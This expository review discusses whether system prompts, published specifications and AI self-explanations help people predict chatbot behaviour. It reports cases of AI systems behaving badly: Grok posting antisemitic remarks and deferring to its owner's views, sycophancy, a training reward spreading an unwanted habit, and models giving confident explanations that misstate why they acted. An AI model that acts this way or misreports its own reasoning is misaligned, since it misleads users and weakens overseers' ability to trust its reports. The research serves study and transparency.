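People who read a chatbot's system prompt, or even write it, may still predict its behavior poorly. At MIT, 80 people wrote prompts for their own chatbots and still misjudged most of the chatbot personality traits that researchers measured. Companies have also been surprised by the effects of their own prompts. No study seems to have compared the predictions of people who can read an assistant's system prompt with those of people who can't, so nobody knows how much reading it helps.

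Most of the evidence in this section is about settings that somebody wrote or could read. The exception is an experiment in which researchers told people what kind of chatbot to expect without showing them any settings.

### People who wrote the prompt themselves

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to each write a system prompt of at least 100 characters for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Before chatting with their chatbot, participants rated how they expected it to behave on eight scales from 0 to 10. Each scale ran between two opposite traits, such as sycophantic (flattering and too quick to agree) and honest.

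The researchers compared these ratings with persona scores they computed from the model's internal activity. They treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, so a rating of 8 out of 10 towards honest counted as 0.6 for honest and 0 for sycophantic. That made 16 traits, but they left out "toxic" because nobody's prompt scored above zero for it.

On all 15 remaining traits, people who expected more of a trait tended to have written prompts that scored higher for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But the average expected rating differed significantly from the average score on 11 of the 15.

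| Scale | How participants' expectations differed from the scores | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic or unempathetic | Too empathetic | 0.74 |
| Encouraging or discouraging | Too encouraging | 1.19 |
| Truthful or hallucinatory (making things up) | Too truthful | 0.98 |
| Honest or sycophantic | Too honest, not sycophantic enough | 1.06 and 0.42 |
| Funny or serious | Too funny, not serious enough | 1.04 and 1.82 |
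| Casual or formal | Too casual, not formal enough | 1.06 and 0.35 |
| Social or antisocial | Slightly too antisocial | 0.23 |
| Respectful or toxic | Slightly not respectful enough | 0.29 |

The size of the error is the average error divided by how much the errors varied between people. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. (For respect the paper prints 0.17, but its test statistic implies 0.29.)

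Karny and colleagues call the pattern optimism because participants overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. That fits the results for honesty and sycophancy, but participants also underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be, and their largest error was about seriousness, which is neither good nor bad in itself. The count of 11 also includes some mistakes twice, because placing a chatbot too close to honest means placing it too far from sycophantic. Still, participants got at least one end of every scale wrong.

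### How a persona score works

The chatbots ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona score measures how far the activations at the end of a system prompt point in a direction that the researchers associate with a trait. For empathy, they found the direction and the score in five steps:

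1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for empathy and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which made 400 replies, and the researchers recorded its activations.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy of each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the detached prompts that scored below 50.
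4. They averaged the activations for each kind of reply and subtracted the detached average from the empathetic one. The result is the persona vector, *b*.
5. They took the activations *a* from the last piece of a participant's system prompt and calculated the score *s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the empathetic replies averaged (5, 4) and the detached ones (1, 1), then their difference *b* is (4, 3) and its length ‖*b*‖ is 5. A participant's prompt with activations (5, 5) would score (5 × 4 + 5 × 3) / 5 = 7. The researchers then divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to be as extreme as possible. If that highest score was 10, this chatbot would be rated 70% empathetic.

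This method is fast because it gives a result before the chatbot writes anything, but that result is an imperfect proxy for what the chatbot then writes. To check the scores, the researchers had Haiku write 25 new prompts for each trait, asking for levels from 1 to 5. They then measured the share of the variation in scores that the requested level explained (R²). It was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

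Prompts that ask for more empathy get higher scores. However, the check compared the scores with what the prompts requested, not with how Llama replied, and the paper reports no comparison between participants' scores and their chatbots' actual messages.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that zero is neutral. In the two-number example, a prompt halfway between the empathetic and detached averages would score 3.9, and so appear 39% empathetic. A similar shift could make ordinary prompts look serious, which might explain part of the largest error in the table. The researchers also found that shorter prompts got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote a long prompt could seem to have overestimated its effect. They acknowledge that their rating scale, with only five steps on either side of the middle, was coarse and may have made people's expectations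 look more extreme than they were.

The correlations are more trustworthy than the errors because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change them. People could tell roughly what their prompt would encourage. It is less certain than the count of 11 traits suggests that they misjudged how strongly the prompt would encourage it.

### Showing people the predicted traits

After making their forecasts, 42 of the participants saw a circular chart of their chatbot's persona scores, with longer wedges for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could edit the prompt at any time.

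People rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05, but it made no measurable difference to what they did. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for people without it, and the final chatbots had similar scores in both groups. The two groups also felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour.

People who had seen the chart reported higher trust, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = .042). This is weak evidence that the chart caused the difference, because it was the only significant result among the paper's ten group comparisons of questionnaire answers. The chart group also started out slightly more trusting, though not significantly so, and trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the chart would have increased people's trust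 without making them more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

The experiment can't show whether the chart made forecasts more accurate, because participants gave their forecasts before they saw it and never gave new ones. The researchers would have had to ask for new forecasts afterwards, preferably about a different prompt so that participants couldn't copy their answers from the chart. One participant did get a useful warning from the chart. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw that neither ranked highly, and then caught the chatbot giving false information.

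### Grok's instructions

Companies have more practice at writing system prompts than these participants, and they can test a prompt before using it. They still get surprises.

Late on 7 July 2025, a software update at xAI accidentally restored old instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, sometimes without any prompting. xAI experimented with the instructions to find out which had caused this, and blamed three in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which sound harmless, told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

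According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones. Matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is about gardening. To foresee the harm, the author would have had to imagine Grok following the instruction in replies to the worst posts on X. An instruction's effect depends on the input, and people who write instructions probably think mostly of ordinary inputs.

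People who followed Grok's published prompt focused on the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI added over the 4 July weekend and deleted on 9 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that the antisemitic posts came after the line was added. The deletion suggests that xAI may have suspected the same cause at first. But its later statement instead blamed older instructions, and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people doesn't appear anywhere in the published history. If xAI's own explanation is correct, someone who had carefully read every published version would still have had the wrong configuration in mind.

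According to Maginative, Elon Musk, xAI's owner, wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that too much of the problem came from the underlying model.

The Decoder reports that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions. Its system prompt had not asked for this and told it to look for sources representing all sides. According to xAI, when a user asked what the model thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what its maker had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about the time it had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records the instructions that xAI added to stop both behaviours.

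These cases show that an author can be wrong about an instruction's effect, and that the published text may not include the part that affects the system's behavior. They can't show how often developers misjudge a prompt, because they became news only after going badly. Also, no one recorded a forecast beforehand.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy preset

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a more harmless surprise. ChatGPT's personality presets used to include one called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins. Yet Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in them, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

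The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company thinks later training spread the habit further by reusing some of the model's own answers as examples.

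OpenAI retired the preset in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had the preset but mentioned goblins even more than the previous model, because its training began before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

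Someone who knew the text of every preset would have expected people who avoided Nerdy to avoid its quirks too. The instruction in Codex was a better clue to the model's habits than the Nerdy prompt, since a developer has little reason to forbid mentions of raccoons unless the model keeps bringing them up. Similarly, anyone who read the new rule in Grok's prompt against repeating Musk's opinions could have guessed that Grok had been repeating them. But readers can't tell from a prohibition how often the model will break it.

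### How reliably models follow system prompts

A model can fail to follow a clear instruction even when the result is easy to check. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested 16 models on questions about images, with a system message that told them, for example, to adopt a persona or answer in a particular format. In half of the tests, the user explicitly asked for something that contradicted the system message. The table covers four of the models.

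| Model | Followed the system message when the user's request was compatible | Followed it when the user contradicted it | Accuracy on the questions with a default prompt | Accuracy with a compatible system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% | 83.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% | 76.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% | 78.1% | 46.2% |

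A reader who assumed the model would obey its system message whatever the user said would be right in about five out of six conflicts with GPT-5.4 but only one in twelve with Qwen. The same system message therefore supports very different predictions for different models, and many users don't know which model they are using.

The last two columns show that adding a system message made every model much worse at answering the question about the image. The messages didn't mention this effect, and someone who adds a formatting rule probably doesn't expect it. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, because another AI model, GPT-5-Mini, judged all the answers and may have found it harder to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. The tested models are also no longer the newest.

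Results from text-only tests vary just as widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of its conflicts with the user. When a conflicting instruction arrived through a tool, such as text on a web page, they followed the user in only 69.6% of cases. Overall scores across both kinds of conflict ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

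A reader who knows the official ranking of instructions can still wrongly predict whether moving an instruction will strengthen or weaken it. System prompts are supposed to outrank user messages, so moving an instruction to the system prompt should make it stronger. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as instructions to answer in two different languages. It compared placing both instructions in the user's message with placing one in the system prompt. Moving an instruction to the system prompt weakened it in three of the models, by 26 and 29 percentage points in two Llama models and 15 in a Qwen model.

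All of these tests used instructions that a model either follows or breaks. An instruction to be warm or to steer customers towards brand A leaves more room for interpretation, so someone who reads it also has to guess how strongly the model will act on it.

### How reliably models follow published specifications

Some developers also publish a behaviour specification describing how they want their models to behave under any system prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec ran to about 28,000 words in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), so few users are likely to have read it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, announced OpenAI's own tests of how closely its models follow the document.

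*SpecEval*, a study by outside researchers (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), tried to measure how often AI models follow their own company's specification. It wrote test questions for each statement in three companies' specifications and had each company's model judge its own answers. Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's specification in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's followed theirs in 75.9%, and Google's in 64%. The models date from 2025 or earlier. *SpecEval* also deliberately chose questions that would produce both good and bad answers, so these rates don't describe what an ordinary user would see.

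The exact wording of a specification can mislead judges as well as readers. Under OpenAI's specification, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also offer only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for breaking the rule, although CPR could save the person's life. A reader would have predicted the models' behaviour correctly from the rule's title but incorrectly from its detailed text.

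Newer models follow their specifications more closely. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an AI auditor put models in situations designed to make them break the rules. The violation rate on Anthropic's specification fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

This makes specifications much more useful for predicting what a model won't do than which permitted answer it will choose. A shopping assistant could recommend brand A, B or C and still follow its developer's specification perfectly, so a customer who had read all 28,000 words would be no better at guessing the brand than one who hadn't.

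### Telling people what to expect

A company can tell users what an assistant is like without disclosing its settings. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which researchers at MIT and Arizona State University tested the effect of such descriptions. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

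The researchers divided the participants into three groups and gave each group a different description of the chatbot. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that replies using fixed rules. The descriptions had nothing to do with how either chatbot worked.

| What the researchers told people | Share who believed it |
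|---|---|
| The chatbot has good intentions and cares about you | 88% |
| The chatbot has no motives | 79% |
| The chatbot has malicious intentions and will try to deceive you | 44% |

People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental-health advice as more effective. Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the experiment with Ruby Liu and worked on the persona-score study, concludes that how an AI system comes across depends partly on the person using it.

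Every group got a description, so the percentages don't show what people would have believed without one. If most people already assume that a support chatbot is caring or neutral, the first two descriptions may have changed few minds. The third, negative description seems to have changed many, since nearly half of its readers believed it about the same chatbots that others found caring. Liu suggests that it mostly made people suspicious and left them to form their own opinion. People might also doubt a warning about a real hidden instruction. In the book experiment, most customers reported no bias even after a warning and labels.

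The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote more positively, and it answered more positively. The gap in tone between the groups widened as the conversation went on. Overall, the descriptions had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

Telling people what to expect from a chatbot can partly make the expectation come true. Suppose that a chatbot replies warmly to 80% of warm messages and 40% of cold ones. People told to expect care send warm messages 90% of the time, and people told to expect manipulation do so 50% of the time. The first group gets warm replies 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of the time, and the second group only 60%. Each group would find some support for what it had heard, although the descriptions changed only the users' inputs *x* and not the configuration *c*.

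A researcher who tested predictions in free conversation could therefore mistake a false description for useful information. People who had heard that the chatbot was caring would predict warm replies and get them more often than people who hadn't. The researcher can avoid this mistake by having everyone predict the replies to the same prepared messages. In this example, the chatbot would then reply warmly to a warm message 80% of the time for both groups, and the description would no longer help anyone predict its replies.

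Participants in the experiment didn't predict any replies, so it measured their beliefs and impressions but not their accuracy. The results suggest that people easily believe a reassuring description whether or not it is true, which is a reason to prefer disclosures that outsiders can check.

### Should companies publish their system prompts?

The simplest argument for publishing is that users have a right to know what a company has told the assistant to do. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, once gave this as the reason the company didn't protect Grok's prompts. Users also can't rely on the assistant to tell them. When someone asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt in July 2025, it said it couldn't show it and agreed that its instructions forbade it. Willison later added that the cause might have been a display error, and that outsiders had no way to be sure.

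Published prompts also let people test what a prompt does instead of guessing from its text. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said under its May 2025 prompt that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. Under the July prompt, it gave an answer, as The Decoder reports. Ordinary users are unlikely to run such tests, but they can read the results.

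Neumann and colleagues note that secrecy can protect a company's proprietary methods as well as its safeguards. Protecting safeguards is a strong reason to hide instructions on dangerous requests, but a weak reason to hide an instruction to favour a sponsor, because customers can do little harm with that knowledge. A company could publish its commercial and political instructions and keep some safety rules private.

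A published prompt can also give people false confidence. xAI updated its public collection of prompts by hand, and the collection lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even then, readers would not see the rest of the configuration, including the training, which is where OpenAI's goblins came from. The Decoder makes this point about Grok, whose training remained largely undisclosed after xAI published its prompts.

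These arguments favor publishing more over publishing nothing. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish their model specifications and also report how closely their models follow them. Published system prompts would likewise be more useful if developers reported their effects. For example, a customer would have a usable forecast if told that an instruction raises an assistant's recommendations of brand A from 30% to 90% of answers about jackets, but not if shown only the instruction. However, Neumann and colleagues say that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of what their system prompts do.

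### What nobody has tested

None of these studies compared predictions with and without the system prompt in view. Neither did the book experiment or the survey of users.

The experiment by He and colleagues gives the best hint of what such a comparison might find. Participants mispredicted GPT-4o's choices even though they could read its instructions, but those instructions contained almost nothing about how generous or cautious it would be. A prompt that names brand A would be far more informative. Reading it should help most when the instruction is specific, the model follows it reliably and the prompt's author anticipated the customer's question. It should help least with behaviour like Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, for which the prompt contained no instruction.

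## Do explanations of a system's answers help people predict its next ones?

Explanations of a system's answers sometimes help people predict what it will do next, but they can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy, as they did for 28 volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations and then predicted its answers. Explanations helped more in a self-driving car, where a display showed what the car's software was reacting to. When AI models made the predictions instead of people, explanations improved their accuracy by zero to about 30 percentage points.

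Almost all of this evidence concerns systems in their default state. In the experiments with language models, whoever made the predictions could read the whole question, including any hint the researchers had planted in it, and the researchers had not hidden a system prompt from them.

### One trial from start to finish

Explaining one answer is different from disclosing a configuration, such as a system prompt, that applies to every conversation. A customer who asks Acme's shopping assistant why it chose a particular jacket might be told that the jacket has taped seams and costs less than most. If the real cause was an instruction to steer customers to Acme's products, the customer will wrongly expect the assistant to prefer a cheaper jacket with taped seams from another maker.

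Researchers usually test explanations with counterfactual prediction, which means using a system's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to an altered question. In one trial by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would avoid taking active measures. The altered question swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue straight again, but it swerved.

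The men died in both of the model's answers, so someone who ignored the explanation and guessed that the model was sparing women would have predicted both. The model answered each version only once, so its answer might also have changed by chance. One trial therefore proves little, and researchers need many to measure how much explanations improve the accuracy of people's predictions (the simulatability gain).

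### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. The questions had yes-or-no answers and needed some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In a second phase, they could also see GPT-4's explanation when making their predictions. They were told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

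The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, because they suspected that the benefit of an explanation depends on the question that follows it.

| How the researchers altered the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
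| Had Llama 3.3 write a related question | 58% | 58% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write one | 56% | 54% |
| Had GPT-4 write one | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption ("If there were no king but a president…") | 36% | 40% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

There were 100 questions of each kind, so the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The volunteers saw the explanations in the second phase, so a second look at the problem may also have helped them. Hong and Roth's summary that explanations consistently help people is therefore too strong, and their description of the gains as "modest and uneven" fits better.

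Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. How much harm this does depends on how people use their confidence. Suppose, using invented confidence levels, that a person goes from 70% to 90% sure of each prediction after reading the explanations, while accuracy rises from 61.4% to 63.4% as in the experiment. The person's expected Brier score worsens from 0.244 to 0.303. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the explanations would have taken the person from slightly better than that baseline to worse than it, even though more of the predictions were right.

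According to their notes, some volunteers found a rule in the explanation and applied it. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, so one volunteer concluded that it would deny that most American pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Others already expected the model to repeat its first answer, and the explanation only confirmed that expectation. When the altered question changed an important condition, the explanation often didn't cover the change. One volunteer read that something would be possible "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer after a condition changed.

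Explanations could also distract people with plausible details that do not determine the model's next answer. In an example from Hong and Roth, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous. People sometimes abandoned a correct guess because of such details.

The most worrying results came from questions that reversed an assumption. Without explanations, people were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they were probably relying on a misleading rule of thumb. The explanations barely corrected this error. A hidden instruction could cause the same problem by changing a condition that the customer takes for granted.

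### What a self-driving car is reacting to

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different kind of explanation. Several of the researchers work for Motional, whose car they tested. The car's planning software considers 146 possible paths and picks the one most like a human driver's. The researchers rebuilt its last stage to score the situation on a few concepts, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and then choose a path using only those scores. A display shows the driver the scores as percentages.

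A chatbot's explanation can be unrelated to how it reached its answer. The scores on this display are part of the car's decision, so they show what the software is responding to even if it has misread the road. They often described the road wrongly, and only 23% of the concepts the software reported on test data were present.

The team drove the car on a private track and waited for it to do something surprising. In one case it kept stopping just before a pickup zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. The display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. In another case the car stopped beside a traffic cone, with a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.

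In one case, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but its score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later discovered that nobody had configured the planning software to receive information about cyclists. It had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had been braking. A driver who went only by the car's behaviour would have predicted every stop correctly without suspecting this hidden configuration.

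One driver's experience on a track is weak evidence, so the researchers showed recordings of these events to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the concept scores, each person picked a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation changed, for example if someone removed the cone. The scores helped 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others better understand why the car had acted as it did, though becoming more confident in a reason that was already correct also counted as an improvement. People whose understanding improved tended to make better predictions.

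Another experiment, with 100 people, had a proper comparison group. The researchers recorded new scenes in Las Vegas while a human drove and the planning software ran in the background. Half of the scenes were surprising. One group saw the concept scores, and the other saw about the same amount of information on the car's motion. The researchers paused each scene and asked participants what the car was taking into account, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if something changed.

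In the surprising scenes, the group with concept scores predicted the car's behaviour 0.61 standard deviations better than the comparison group. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with scores did better than about 73% of the comparison group (margin of error 58% to 84%). Their answers about what the car was taking into account and why it was acting that way improved even more. In the unsurprising scenes, the scores made no significant difference to any of these three measures.

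People can usually predict ordinary driving without help, so the average benefit of an explanation over a whole journey would be smaller than 0.61. But drivers most need to predict the car at surprising moments. The scenes resembled the ones on the track, where the concept scores had already proved useful, so the gain may be smaller for surprises that none of the concepts describe.

The display is more like the cockpit mode displays that Sarter and Woods recommended than like a chatbot's account of itself. It constantly shows part of the machine's internal state, which the driver can compare with the road. For the stops near the pickup zone, however, the team used a simpler version of the software that calculated the displayed concept scores alongside the decision without using them to make it.

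### When AI models make the predictions

With AI predictors, researchers can run thousands of trials. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and to explain their answers. The altered question described another person from the same data who differed in one or two details, such as age. Five models, including four of the 18, made the predictions.

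Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the five predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. Explanations from the most helpful models removed about a third of the errors that the predictors made without explanations.

The AI predictors' main weakness was expecting answers to change too often. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one between 17% and 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers instead assumed that the answer would stay the same. Explanations that help AI predictors by making them expect fewer changes may therefore not help people.

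Much of the help also came from information that any capable model could have supplied. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5). These substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. This suggests that explanations help mostly by spelling out a sensible line of reasoning. If so, they would be least useful when a system behaves differently from other models, as an assistant with a secret instruction to promote brand A does.

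Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. The normalised gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas like the one about the car. On those dilemmas, explanations from Google's Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30%, meaning that predictors did worse with them than without them.

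The form of the explanation also matters. In a later experiment, Hong and Roth asked three small models questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while short justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.

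| What the predictor read | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 points |
| The model's justification after answering | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by another model | About 2 points |
| The single most influential word or phrase | About 0 |

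Quoting the influential sentence worked much better than having GPT-4o-mini turn the evidence into smoother prose. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be specific to this task, because both questions concerned the same passage and reasoning about one could practically answer the other. In the experiment with general-knowledge questions, AI predictors gained slightly more from justifications than from step-by-step reasoning.

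*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from the ordinary explanations it tested. The researchers looked for strange behaviour across a large set of prompts, mostly from real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a small piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. Two values in the code were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't have. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

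Five predictors, from a small Gemma model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read such a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would greatly change the behaviour. They did this with and without an explanation from the original model, which was either a small or a very large Qwen model. Neither model's explanations improved the predictions.

### Why the results disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. If a model's stated reason for classifying a patient as healthy is normal blood pressure, that reason applies fairly well to the next patient. Karvonen and colleagues chose unexpected behaviour, so the most sensible-sounding reason is less likely to be the real one. They also accounted for chance more carefully, usually running each version of a prompt 30 times and counting an edit as effective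 only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points.

The choice of altered questions can change the result even when the model and its explanations stay the same. The volunteers' results ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 2, depending on how Hong and Roth altered the question. A researcher could make explanations look useful by choosing questions that restate them, or useless by choosing questions people can already answer.

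Hase and Potts (2026) report that for one test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they kept only altered questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. The predictor then has to rely on the explanation, because its own opinion won't match the model's answer. This is a good way to test explanations, but it doesn't show how much they would help with ordinary questions.

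In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, predictors that did better without explanations usually gained less from them.

| Predictor | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

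Stronger predictors gained less even in the last column, which adjusts for their having less room to improve. They may already have worked out much of what the explanations contained. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with general-knowledge questions, where explanations raised a weaker AI predictor's score by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Their predictors could apparently decline to guess, so some of that gain may come from guessing more often.

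Randomness in the models' answers also limits how much explanations can help. In a separate check, Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer the questions many times. A predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have removed 78% of the errors for one model and 91% for the other. The explanations removed about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the remaining errors.

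None of this explains why people gained so little. Hong and Roth's volunteers were wrong almost 40% of the time without explanations, so they had plenty of room to improve, but explanations gained them only 2 points. An AI predictor agreed with their yes-or-no predictions just 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. AI predictors may be better at extracting information from explanations, or less easily distracted by a persuasive detail, so their gains should not count as evidence that ordinary users would gain as much.

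### Can training make explanations more useful?

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps a second model predict their answers. The first model wrote out its reasoning on a question, and the second used that reasoning to predict the first model's answer to an altered version of the question. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the second model predicted correctly. Hase and Potts then trained the first model on the successful rewrites.

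In their main test, the original question contained a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the altered question did not. Useful reasoning would reveal whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers scored predictors on the geometric mean of how often they caught hints that changed the answer and how often they correctly dismissed hints that didn't. A predictor that caught 90% of the first kind and correctly dismissed 40% of the second would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. Training raised the score by about 35 points.

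The training improved predictions for more general altered questions by only 2 points, and it did not carry over from hints that favour an answer to hints that argue against one. The models had learned to report a familiar kind of influence but had not become much better at explaining themselves in general. The training aimed only to make them mention that they were following the professor, not to stop them from doing so.

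Karvonen and colleagues trained their two Qwen models on thousands of reports about what had caused their own strange behaviour. The trained models wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which could predict better from the conversation alone. The researchers note that this test may understate what the models had learned, because an explanation can be mostly right without covering the edit being tested. In a preliminary check on cases with one clear cause, the models mentioned that cause more often than before training.

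The researchers got better results by training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, instead of asking for an explanation. Both models improved greatly and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. But a Llama model trained on the same data about the small Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so there was no sign that Qwen was using private knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for a model's own explanations over another model's, but only of 2 to 4 points of normalised gain.

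Tools that interpret a model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three such tools, and none led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools often identified the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

### Do explanations reveal a hidden influence?

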